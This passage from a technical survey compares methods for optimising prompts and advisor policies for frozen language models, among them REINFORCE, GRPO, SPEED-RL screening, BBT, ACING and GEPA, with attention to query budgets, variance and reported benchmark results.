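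Diao and colleagues capped BDPL at 8,000 calls when the frozen model was RoBERTa, an older language model with public weights. With a GPT-3 model, it converged within 12,000 calls. (One BDPL call seems to carry a batch of sentences, so calls and queries aren't quite the same unit.) At the prices of the time, training and testing together cost from $3.20 on the smallest GPT-3 model to $161.50 on the largest. A short learned prompt can save more on test queries than it costs to train. On the largest model, putting worked examples in every prompt instead cost $206.10 with no training, because the examples made each test query longer.

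Asawa and colleagues estimated that training would take 32,000 queries, with 200 training questions, 20 epochs and eight pieces of advice per question. They expected this to cost thousands of dollars on a frontier model, which was beyond their budget. The cost depends mostly on the length of the answers. If a reasoning model wrote 10,000 tokens per answer, each query would cost $0.416 and the whole run about $13,300.

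PromptPG took comparatively few queries to train, fewer than a single pass over the 7,686 test problems in *Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning*.

Making the policy's task easier can save queries. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, 75-token prompts needed more queries to catch up with 50-token ones. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, the policy has to discover each user's preferred review length from the rewards. When its instructions told it to think about length, the average reward reached 0.941 after 5 epochs. Without that hint, the average was 0.749 after 5 epochs and took 20 to reach 0.941. With 450 training prompts and groups of eight, the one-sentence hint would have saved 54,000 queries.

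### Groups with identical rewards

With GRPO or a leave-one-out baseline, the queries for a question are wasted when all its draws earn the same reward. If the success rate under the current policy is $p$, the probability of this among $n$ draws is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate | 4 draws | 8 draws | 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 80% or 20% | 41% | 17% | 0.1% |
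| 90% or 10% | 66% | 43% | 3% |
| 95% or 5% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 92% | 72% |

A policy that improves also pushes more questions towards 100%, so the waste can grow during training.

Active Question Answering had this problem even with 20 rewrites per clue. When Buck and colleagues prepared the data for their answer-picking network, they removed every clue whose rewrites all earned the same reward, and lost about half the data. Chance can't explain so many ties, because the reward was F1, which has many possible values, so rewording probably made no difference for those clues.

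Mixed rewards don't guarantee that a question is useful either, because they can come only from variation in the frozen model's answers. If the frozen model answers correctly half the time whatever the policy chooses, eight draws will give mixed rewards 99% of the time, but the policy has nothing to learn from them. By contrast, when a model writes its own answers and a fixed checker grades them, mixed rewards show that some actions are better than others.

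### Success rates and the signal-to-noise ratio

*SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) relates a question's success rate to its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. In the running example with a known baseline, seven draws bring the noise down to the size of the gradient, so one draw has an SNR of 1/7.

For $N \geq 3$ draws with a leave-one-out baseline, and a success rate below 1/4 or above 3/4, they prove that

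$$\mathrm{SNR} < 4N\,p\,(1-p).$$

The proof considers how many of the $N$ draws succeed. If $W$ do, the estimate is on average the true gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{W(N-W)}{N(N-1)\,p(1-p)}.$$

With a success rate of 1% and eight draws, this factor is zero 92% of the time. When exactly one draw succeeds, it is about 13. The average is right, but it comes from rare, oversized updates.

The proof doesn't require the policy to write the answer itself, so the bound also applies with a frozen model. However, it is only an upper limit on the SNR. The stronger model in the earlier example succeeds 95%, 94% or 93% of the time, depending on the worked example. Under the bound, an SNR of 1 could take as few as five draws, but it actually takes about 1,700.

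Zhang and colleagues also connect the SNR to progress. If the objective is smooth enough (its gradient changes by no more than the distance moved), one update with a learning rate of 1 raises expected reward by at least

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla J\|^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}}\Big).$$

When the SNR is below 1, this guarantees nothing, and the remedy is a smaller step. Choosing the best learning rate in the same inequality gives a guaranteed gain of

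$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla J\|^2\;\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}.$$

In the running example, one update from seven draws guarantees half of the noise-free gain. Seven updates, each from one draw, guarantee an eighth each, or seven eighths in total if the gradient barely changes between them. Larger batches therefore don't save queries, but they do save time, because a program can send a batch's queries in parallel.

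### Screening questions before spending the full budget

SPEED-RL first draws four to eight answers to a question. If they are all right or all wrong, it drops the question for now. Otherwise it draws more, for a total of 24 in the experiments, and uses all 24 in the update. To save time, it draws the remaining answers for one batch together with the first answers for the next.

The potential saving is large because many training sets contain questions that a model never answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues had two models attempt each of 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%.

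Suppose the model always fails on half the questions and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Drawing 24 answers to every question takes 48 queries per useful question. With four screening draws, the program accepts 87.5% of the useful questions and needs about 29 queries for each one it accepts.

In the experiments, SPEED-RL reached its accuracy targets 3.3 times faster on average, with individual speedups from 1.1 to 6.1 times. One 7-billion-parameter model took 2.9 hours instead of 12.6 to reach 45% accuracy on held-out problems. The method was also about three times faster than DAPO, an existing algorithm that discards uniform groups only after drawing every answer. These are savings in time rather than queries, and the models being trained wrote the answers themselves. The results are also provisional, because since September 2025 the preprint has opened with a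 note that it contains an issue under investigation and that its results may change.

Screening with eight initial draws instead of four let through more questions with extreme success rates, and accuracy tended to rise more slowly.

### What filtering does to the objective

The effect on the objective depends on when the program discards a question. If it finishes all the draws before dropping the groups whose rewards are all equal, it removes only zero terms from the gradient estimate, provided the baseline is leave-one-out. When a share $m$ of groups has mixed rewards, averaging over those alone multiplies the expected gradient by $1/m$ and leaves its direction unchanged. This saves no queries, because the program has already made them for the groups it drops.

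*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) filters this way when training a small policy to steer a frozen diffusion model, which fills in the words of a text in parallel instead of from left to right. The policy chooses which words to keep and which to blank out and predict again. Each main run used 32,768 mixed groups of eight answers, or 262,144 answers, not counting the discarded groups. Each answer took between 4 and 64 calls to the model. That many calls is practical only when the model runs on the researchers' own machines.

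Early screening changes the objective, because it also rejects questions whose later draws would have been mixed. Zhang and colleagues derive the exact weight that SPEED-RL gives each question's gradient. With 4 screening draws and 20 more, the weights relative to a question at 50% are:

| Success rate | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.73 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.50 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.36 |
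| 99% or 1% | 0.23 |

This is the opposite of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which favours questions with extreme success rates.

The weights are always positive, so a policy that answers every question correctly is still the best one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method speeds up training without sacrificing the goal. That holds if some policy can answer every question correctly, but a policy steering a frozen model often has to do worse on one question to do better on another. Suppose switching to a new prompt would raise the success rate on an easy question from 85% to 95% and lower it on an equally common one from 53% to 47%. Average accuracy would rise by two points. If the policy currently uses each prompt half the time, its success rates on the two questions are 90% and 50%, and the screening gives the first question half the weight of the second. The ten-point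 gain then counts as five points, less than the six-point loss, so training moves away from the better prompt.

A baseline from outside the group avoids much of the waste without filtering. If a program uses a question's past success rate of 0.6 as the baseline, a group of eight correct answers still pushes the policy towards the actions that produced them. Such a program should keep groups whose rewards are all equal, since dropping them would bias the gradient.

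### Varying the number of draws

A program can also keep every question and give some more draws than others. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predict each question's success rate, use the predictions to calculate variances, and allocate the draws to minimise the variance of the update within a fixed budget.

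A simple case shows how much this can reduce the variance. If question $i$ contributes variance $V_i/n_i$ with $n_i$ draws, the best split of a fixed total makes $n_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{V_i}$. If $V_i$ is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$ and two questions have success rates $p_i$ of 50% and 5%, the best split of 16 draws is 11 and 5, which gives 13% less variance than 8 and 8. The gain is smaller than from skipping hopeless questions altogether, but the objective stays the same as long as the program sets each $n_i$ before drawing and gives each question's average equal weight.

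*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a method closer to SPEED-RL, in which a few pilot draws identify the questions with the highest reward variance. Its thresholds are deliberately asymmetric, keeping hard questions with an occasional success and dropping nearly solved ones, on the grounds that the hard questions will soon become informative and the nearly solved ones no longer are. This reasoning suits a model that improves during training, but a frozen model does not, so a question it answers correctly 5% of the time may stay at 5% whatever the policy does.

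Success rates also don't measure whether a question is relevant to the target task. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses training sets that differ from that task. Its method gives more draws to the questions that most influence progress towards the target, and fewer to those that keep producing identical rewards. For a frozen model, a similar rule would favour questions on which the choice of action changes the success rate. Measuring that takes several draws of each of several actions, so it may use more queries than it saves.

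### Trying every action once

When there are few actions and the frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, sampling can be more expensive than trying everything. With one example per prompt, PromptPG's training questions and candidate examples form only $160 \times 20 = 3{,}200$ combinations. Querying each of them once and storing the results takes fewer queries than the 4,800 that PromptPG could spend. The program then knows $q(x,a)$ for every combination and can compute the exact gradient on the training set:

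$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{160}\sum_x \sum_a q(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

The stored results don't depend on the policy, so this works for every later policy. A developer can run thousands of updates, change the learning rate or replace the network without sending another query. Luck in sampling examples no longer affects the policy, which removes the main cause of early settling. The results also show the highest possible training accuracy, which is the share of questions that at least one example gets right. If that is barely above the accuracy of choosing examples at random, there is no point in training a selector.

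Enumeration takes fewer queries whenever there are fewer actions than planned draws per question. PromptPG plans up to 30 draws, so enumeration takes fewer queries for the 20 single examples but not for the 380 ordered pairs. Trying all the pairs on every question would take 60,800 queries, or about $3,400 at the price above. A shortcut is to test the single examples first, keep the best five for each question and then test the 20 ordered pairs among them. This takes 6,400 queries in total, but it misses pairs whose examples work well only together.

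Caching during ordinary sampling saves few queries at first. If a policy draws pairs at random with repeats allowed, 30 draws for a question contain about 29 different pairs. Caching saves more as the policy concentrates on a few pairs.

Enumeration is much less attractive when the frozen model's answers are random. With ten queries per combination, the single-example case would take 32,000 queries, and the estimate for each combination would still have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The highest-scoring of the 20 examples would often rank first by chance. Even exact results cover only the 160 training questions, so overfitting remains a risk.

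### Advisor Models: training on a cheap model

A policy that writes text has too many possible outputs to enumerate, but it can learn with a cheap frozen model and then work with an expensive one. Asawa and colleagues did this with Advisor Models (2025, revised 2026). Their policy is a small open model, called the advisor, that writes advice on each question. They train the advisor with GRPO on the grades of the frozen model's answers.

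The method for the tax task has an extra step, in which the frozen model first attempts the calculation alone. The advisor comments on the attempt, and the frozen model revises it. This doubles the number of calls to the frozen model at test time, but during training the program can generate the first attempts once and reuse them.

In the software task, the frozen model fixes bugs in one Python library over many steps, and the advisor intervenes every five actions. The reward is 0 for an unresolved bug and between 0.5 and 1 for a resolved one, with higher rewards for fewer steps. To avoid wasting queries, Asawa and colleagues first ran the unaided model five times on each problem and removed those it never solved, which left 56 of 100. A problem that the model solves one time in ten has a 59% chance of being removed this way. The filter also removes problems that the model could solve only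 with good advice.

They compared the results with GEPA, a method that improves a fixed prompt, and gave it as many calls to the reward function as advisor training used. The translation task is from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English. It is scored with chrF, which measures how much the character sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation.

| Task and frozen model | Alone | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor |
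|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Kalamang chrF, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Software bugs resolved, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | – | 61.2% |
| Steps per bug, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | – | 14.4 |

Untrained advice hurt on two of the three tasks. On the tax task, it lowered accuracy by almost 13 points, so part of the gain from training only made up for that loss. On the software task, the untrained advisor had already cut the number of steps, and training mainly restored the share of bugs resolved. Training changed its advice from general plans for finding and fixing a bug to a single search command to run.

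The Kalamang result is the clearest success, since neither GEPA nor untrained advice had any effect and the trained advisor came within 6 points of a human expert's score of 51.6. GEPA may have failed there because it produces one prompt for all sentences, whereas an advisor can comment on the words in each. The tax result comes from only 25 test questions. All the tax percentages are multiples of 0.8, which would fit five runs over those questions, but repeated runs don't make up for having so few questions.

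The advisors then worked with other models without further training:

| Task and new frozen model | Alone | With the trained advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tax accuracy, GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang chrF, GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang chrF, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Steps per bug, Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Steps per bug, GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Only test queries went to the expensive models, which is how Asawa and colleagues cut the cost of training by orders of magnitude. (Their abstract credits the advisor with 24.6% fewer steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but the drop from 31.7 to 26.3 is 17%. The larger figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

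Transfer worked best where the stronger model lacked what the advisor had learned. GPT-5 already translated Kalamang slightly better than GPT-4o mini did with its advisor, so the advice added only 1.6 points. On taxes, GPT-5.2 without advice was hardly better than GPT-4.1 mini, and the advice helped even more than it had in training. Advice in plain language probably transfers better than a choice of examples, which transferred poorly from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

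Asawa and colleagues expect that training directly with a frontier model would work even better, but they did not test this. Comparing the two models without advice before training starts is a cheaper check. If the expensive model doesn't make the cheap model's mistakes, advice that corrects those mistakes will be of little use to it.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 20 epochs of training produced no significant gain even for GPT-4o mini. Asawa and colleagues suggest that the advisor had no useful mathematical knowledge to add. Those queries would have been wasted however they were allocated. When the answering model's weights are available, training it directly is still the better option. On Kalamang, direct training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2 to 42.4, while a 3-billion-parameter advisor raised it to 39.0.

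### Reusing old samples and predicting rewards

Old answers can also be used for more than one update, with importance weights to correct for changes in the policy. Shibaev and colleagues make four updates on each batch, which requires no extra calls, and limit the probability ratios as PPO does. Reuse works well with a frozen model because the model's success rate after a given action doesn't change when the policy does.

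A record of past questions, actions and rewards can also train a second network to predict the reward, written $\hat q(x,a)$. Predictions take very little compute, but a policy trained on them alone would also learn to exploit their errors and seek out the actions the predictor has seen least. The network that picks answers in Active Question Answering is a predictor of this general kind, trained to recognise answers that score above average. Buck and colleagues used it only at test time. It takes the answer as input, so using it doesn't save the query that produces the answer.

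A safer use combines predictions with real rewards. If the actions are few enough to list, the estimate for a question is

$$\sum_{a'} \hat q(x,a')\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a' \mid x) \;+\; \big(r - \hat q(x,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

where $a$ is the sampled action and $r$ its reward. The first term is the gradient that the predictor implies, and the second corrects its errors on average. The sum is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, provided its training data don't include the current reward.

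How much this saves depends on how random the frozen model's answers are. In the running example, a perfect predictor would lower the variance only from 0.14 to 0.12, because the rest comes from randomness in those answers. If the model always gave the same answer to the same query, the predictor would remove all of the variance.

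## Comparison with other methods on the same query budget

REINFORCE learns slowly because each query returns only a noisy grade. Some alternatives use the same grades to search over continuous vectors, while others have a second language model read the frozen model's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. Rewriting can improve a prompt within a few hundred graded answers. Trained policies have reached higher accuracy on several tasks, but probably with many more queries. Most comparisons come from the inventors of one of the methods, and few give every method the same number of queries.

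### Searching over vectors

Black-Box Tuning (BBT), which Tianxiang Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the embeddings of the prompt instead of its words. It uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each round, CMA-ES draws random vectors around its current best guess, measures the frozen model's loss with each one, and moves the guess towards the vectors with the lowest loss.

This is closer to REINFORCE than it looks. Suppose a policy draws the vector $z + \sigma u$, where $z$ is the current guess, $u$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The score with respect to $z$ is $u/\sigma$, so the REINFORCE estimate is $r\,u/\sigma$. If the program also tries the opposite nudge, $z - \sigma u$, the average of the two estimates is

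$$\frac{r_+ - r_-}{2\sigma}\,u.$$

This is the standard zeroth-order gradient estimate, which uses only function values. It needs no baseline because a constant added to both rewards cancels out.

The main difficulty is the number of dimensions, $d$. Even if the reward were a noiseless linear function of the vector, the variance of this estimate would be $d+1$ times the squared length of the gradient. A 50-token prompt for RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, has 51,200 dimensions, so reducing the noise to the size of the gradient would take about 51,000 pairs of queries. BBT therefore searches over only 500 numbers and turns them into a full prompt with a fixed random matrix. By the same formula, 501 pairs would be enough. (CMA-ES uses the ranking of the vectors rather than this formula, but it also benefits from fewer dimensions.)

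Randomness in the frozen model's answers adds a second problem. If the model is right 60% of the time after a nudge in either direction, $r_+ - r_-$ has a variance of 0.48 however small the nudge is, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the variance of the estimate. A loss computed from the frozen model's probabilities avoids most of this noise.

ZO-PoG, from *Collaborative Discrete-Continuous Black-Box Prompt Learning for Language Models* (2025), uses a policy gradient to learn which tokens to start from and a zeroth-order gradient to learn a vector that shifts their embeddings.

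ACING, which Salma Kharrat, Fares Fourati and Marco Canini introduced in 2024, also searches over vectors but sends the frozen model ordinary text. An open model on the researcher's own machine turns each vector into a written instruction. ACING treats the search as a bandit problem, in which the program makes one choice, receives a score and starts again. One network, the critic, learns to predict a vector's score, and another, the actor, learns to propose vectors that the critic rates highly. One score can therefore improve the critic's predictions for similar vectors that the program has never tried. But the actor may also learn to propose vectors that the critic wrongly rates highly.

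### Rewriting prompts from text feedback

GEPA uses much more of each answer. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that keeps a pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that score best on many individual validation questions.
2. The frozen model answers three training questions with this prompt. The program collects its reasoning, its answers, the grades and any text from the grader.
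3. A language model reads all this and writes a revised prompt.
4. The frozen model answers the same three questions with the revised prompt. If the score improves, the program tests the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

The program returns the prompt with the best average validation score at the end. A prompt that is mediocre overall can stay in the pool if it is the best on some questions, which helps keep the search from converging on one idea too early.

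A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information. In GEPA's test on checking claims against Wikipedia, the feedback also lists which documents the system found and which it missed, so the rewriting model gets information about what to fix.

| Method | What it changes | What it learns from one query | What the frozen model's interface must accept and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The probabilities of actions | How good one sampled action was | Text in, an answer that can be graded out |
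| BBT | A vector | How one vector ranks against others | Embeddings in, usually probabilities out |
| ZO-PoG | Token probabilities and a vector | The loss for one set of tokens and one nudge | Embeddings in, usually probabilities out |
| ACING | A vector that becomes an instruction | A score for one vector and a guess about its neighbours | Text in, an answer that can be graded out |
| GEPA | The wording of a prompt | A grade and, often, a reason for it | Text in, an answer that can be graded out |

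### The older comparisons

RLPrompt is an early competing method that also trains a policy. Deng and colleagues added a small trainable layer to distilGPT-2, kept the rest of the model frozen, and used it to write prompts of two or five tokens. For classification, the reward is based on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong label. RLPrompt multiplies this gap by a large number when the prediction is correct. Without this bonus, the policy might find a prompt that makes one label very likely whatever the input.

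Deng and colleagues chose soft Q-learning for RLPrompt because it often beat common policy gradient methods in preliminary experiments. RLPrompt clearly outperformed BBT with learned vectors alone and was slightly better than a version of BBT that combined 50 such vectors with ordinary text. RLPrompt's prompts were often gibberish, but they worked well on other language models.

Diao and colleagues compared their own method, BDPL, with both. The frozen model was RoBERTa-large, each method could make at most 8,000 calls, and there were only a few training examples per class. The scores are averages over eleven datasets and three random seeds:

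| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Manual prompt | 36.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 39.2 |
| BBT | 43.1 |
| RLPrompt | 43.3 |
| BDPL | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 51.5 |

BDPL beat BBT on eight of the eleven datasets. Its average lead across all eleven was 2.7 points, but that falls to 1.8 without a dataset of paraphrases, on which it led by 11.7. RLPrompt and BBT were practically tied.

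With GPT-3, BBT was not an option because the interface accepted only text. Diao and colleagues compared BDPL with OpenAI's fine-tuning service instead, and added up the cost of training and testing:

| GPT-3 model | Manual prompt | BDPL | Fine-tuning | Cost of BDPL | Cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 28.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | $3.20 | $5.60 |
| Babbage | 35.6 | 43.0 | 40.7 | $4.00 | $8.50 |
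| Curie | 38.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 | $16.20 | $42.30 |
| Davinci | 44.0 | 55.0 | 57.2 | $161.50 | $423.20 |

BDPL performed nearly as well as fine-tuning for less than 60% of the cost. On Babbage, its average score was higher than fine-tuning's only because of one dataset about the purpose of citations, where BDPL scored 40.2 and fine-tuning scored 5.2. On the other ten datasets, fine-tuning was about a point better on average.

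These results are dated because the frozen models were far weaker than today's and the tasks consisted of choosing a label. A prompt that began "as time game second family" could help RoBERTa-large judge grammar, but such a prompt is unlikely to help a current model prepare a tax return.

### GEPA against GRPO

The best-known recent comparison is between GEPA and GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues ran both on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

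| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
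| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. GEPA outperformed it on five of the six tasks with 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA made before finding its best prompt for IFBench.

A rollout here is one run of the whole system on one question, including the grading, and it can take more than one model query. For example, the system for HoVer has two modules that write search queries and two that summarise documents, so one rollout can include four model calls. The rollout count also excludes the calls in which a model reads the mistakes and rewrites the prompt, although there were only 17 to 92 of these per optimisation run.

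The comparison is weak evidence about REINFORCE with a frozen model. GRPO trained Qwen3 8B itself, whereas the systems discussed so far train a separate policy and keep the answering model frozen. GRPO also received only the grades, while GEPA used written feedback as well.

GRPO may also have had too few updates. Its listed settings are 500 training steps of 48 rollouts, with gradients accumulated over 20 steps before each update. If both step counts refer to the same kind of step, 24,000 rollouts produced only 25 updates. That could explain why GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. In a simplified version of HoVer, the gap between GRPO and GEPA was similar when GRPO trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set.

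### What the re-runs found

GEPA's own results are noisy too. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) retested the prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had released for GPT-4.1 mini, running each five times. On IFBench, the original scores were 47.8 for the unoptimized prompt, 49.2 for MIPROv2 (an optimizer that searches for instructions and worked examples together) and 52.7 for GEPA. The new averages were 48.4, 51.6 and 50.8, so GEPA's gain over the unoptimized prompt was about half as large and MIPROv2 was slightly ahead.

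Dumitrescu and colleagues also propose a simpler method, ReAPO, in which a single language-model agent tests a prompt, studies the failures and revises it, usually for five rounds. ReAPO performed about as well as GEPA on most of the same six benchmarks with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts. Optimization on all six cost $17.40 instead of $64.50. (They work for UiPath, which sells agent software.)

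Following a single line of revisions hurt ReAPO on a task about insurance claims. An early revision added an instruction to return the answer as plain text instead of using the required tool, and the mistake remained in every later prompt. ReAPO scored 80.2% on this task and GEPA scored 90.3%, although ReAPO was better on three of the other four company tasks.

GEPA spends most of its rollouts on validation. With 300 validation questions, the HotpotQA budget of 6,871 rollouts allows at most 22 full validations. The preliminary test on three questions lets many bad revisions through. Suppose the frozen model answers each question correctly 60% of the time, with independent results. An equally accurate revised prompt still beats the old one on three questions, and so passes the test, 34% of the time. A revision that raises accuracy to 70% passes only 44% of the time, so GEPA discards more than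 half of such improvements.

A smaller validation set leaves more of the budget for new prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) counted how often GEPA called the rewriting model within 1,000 graded answers. It averaged 38 to 45 calls with 16 validation questions and only 3 to 5 with 256. But a small set makes it easier to pick a prompt that scored well by chance. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score among them will on average be about 19 points too high with 16 questions and about 5 points too high with 256.

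GEPA may perform better with less validation than it does by default. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested variants of GEPA that made 20 full validations instead of 30. At least one variant had the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, though testing several variants gave them more chances to win.

### Training a policy that reads critiques

A method can also combine text feedback with policy gradients. Sayana and colleagues train a small prompt-writing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to steer a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each step the policy writes several prompts, the frozen model uses them, and another model writes critiques of the failures. The best prompts go into a buffer with their rewards and critiques, and the policy reads a sample from it before writing its next prompts.

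The critiques are added to the policy's input and do not change the reward, so the derivation of REINFORCE still holds, with the sampled history treated the same way as the question $x$. But the objective shifts during training because the buffer keeps changing. Sayana and colleagues describe the goal as distilling experience, so that the policy eventually writes a good prompt at the first attempt.

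They trained with GRPO, and GEPA started from the same prompts. All scores are percentages:

| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | Trained policy | Did the policy use the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 57.1 | 63.9 | 65.4 | Yes |
| Finding mistakes in reasoning about brackets | 63.3 | 79.2 | 91.3 | Yes |
| Working out who is lying | 52.5 | 67.5 | 90.1 | No |
| Customer service for a shop | 73.9 | 82.6 | 91.3 | No |
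| Customer service for an airline | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | No |

The largest lead over GEPA, 22.6 points on the puzzle about liars, came without any text feedback. The buffer mainly made training faster. On the bracket task, it cut the steps to convergence from 195 to 102 but raised final accuracy only from 88.7% to 91.3%. On the pronoun task, it cut the steps from 180 to 75. Each step with the buffer also needs calls to the model that writes the critiques, so the cost falls by less than the number of steps.

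The test sets were small, with fewer than 50 questions for each reasoning task, and the difference from GEPA on pronouns could easily be chance. The percentages for the shop are all consistent with a test set of 23 cases, which would mean the policy beat GEPA there by two cases. The results on brackets and liars are much more convincing.

Singhal and colleagues use a simpler way to show the policy the frozen model's mistakes. Their policy reads ten of the frozen model's graded answers and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is that prompt's accuracy on the same ten questions. They first removed training questions on which a good prompt did no better than a bad one, which cut the data by up to half for some benchmarks. This filtering removes questions that produce mixed rewards but that the policy can't learn from.

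The policy beat GEPA on a set of puzzles and a set of hard reasoning problems, but on planning problems it scored 46.6%, against 50.8% for GEPA. GEPA had some advantages in this comparison, since a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote its prompts and it could choose its final prompt using the full validation set. The policy had a much larger training budget than GEPA had in its original tests. It wrote 12,800 prompts during training, and testing each on ten questions takes about 128,000 queries.

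### Steering the frozen model at test time

An agent's behaviour can also improve without any change to its prompt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) first records many runs of a frozen agent and trains a small network to predict the reward still to come from any point in a run. At test time, several copies of the agent work on the same task, and at certain steps the program drops copies with poor prospects and duplicates promising ones.

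With an accurate predictor and enough copies, the probability of a run $s$ is proportional to $\pi(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}$, where $\pi(s)$ is its probability under the frozen agent, $r(s)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ controls how strongly rewards count. This distribution is also the optimum of policy-gradient training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With enough copies, the method beat GRPO, which needs access to the weights. However, it uses more queries on every future task, since ten copies can take ten times as many as one.

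### When each method has the advantage

With only a few dozen training questions and a few thousand queries, rewriting the prompt is usually the best method to try first. GEPA had 45 training questions for AIME, and on several tasks it matched GRPO's best validation score within about 400 rollouts. A trained policy would barely have begun to learn by then, unless it chose from a list short enough for the program to try every option.

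The quality of the feedback matters most when the rewriting model doesn't already know the task. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested this by showing the rewriting model only the overall score. With GPT-4.1 mini as the rewriter, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68.5% to 39.3%, because the program never found a better prompt than the original. With GPT-5, it fell only from 68.2% to 66.8%. HotpotQA is a well-known public benchmark, so GPT-5 could probably write a good prompt from what it already knew. On a company's meeting-scheduling task, GPT-5 reached 71.1% with full feedback but only 36.1% with the score alone, which was worse than the unoptimized prompt's 51.4%.

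REINFORCE does not depend on a knowledgeable rewriter, so it makes the most sense when the grader returns only a number and nobody can say what a good prompt would look like.

Competition mathematics is a hard case for prompt rewriting. GRPO beat GEPA on AIME 2025. When Dumitrescu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B both to answer and to rewrite, GEPA's prompt scored 60.7% and the original prompt scored 63.0%. But ReAPO reached 72.0% with the same model, so the problem may be GEPA's search rather than rewriting itself. All these figures are uncertain because the test has only 30 questions.

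One fixed prompt is enough when the same instructions help with every question. It requires no second model at test time, and people can read and edit it. It works less well when each question needs its own information, as in Asawa and colleagues' translation task, because a fixed prompt can cover more cases only by getting longer. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 195 over two rounds of training. It had picked up details of individual training tasks, and performance on new tasks suffered.

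A policy that takes the question as input can avoid this, but it needs enough training questions to learn which differences matter. A policy gradient may not be necessary for choosing worked examples, since Scarlatos and Lan's supervised classifier did almost as well as RetICL on GSM8K.

Training a policy can also save queries if the policy is reused on enough tasks. Singhal and colleagues' policy needs only ten graded answers to write a prompt for a new task, whereas GEPA used an average of 3,936 rollouts per task in its original tests. At one query per rollout, a policy trained with 128,000 queries would match GEPA's total query count after about 33 tasks, but this saving assumes equally good prompts. So far, the policy's prompts have been worse. On a logic benchmark that none of the policies had trained on, three versions of the policy scored between 53.0% and 54.4%, and GEPA scored 65.5%.
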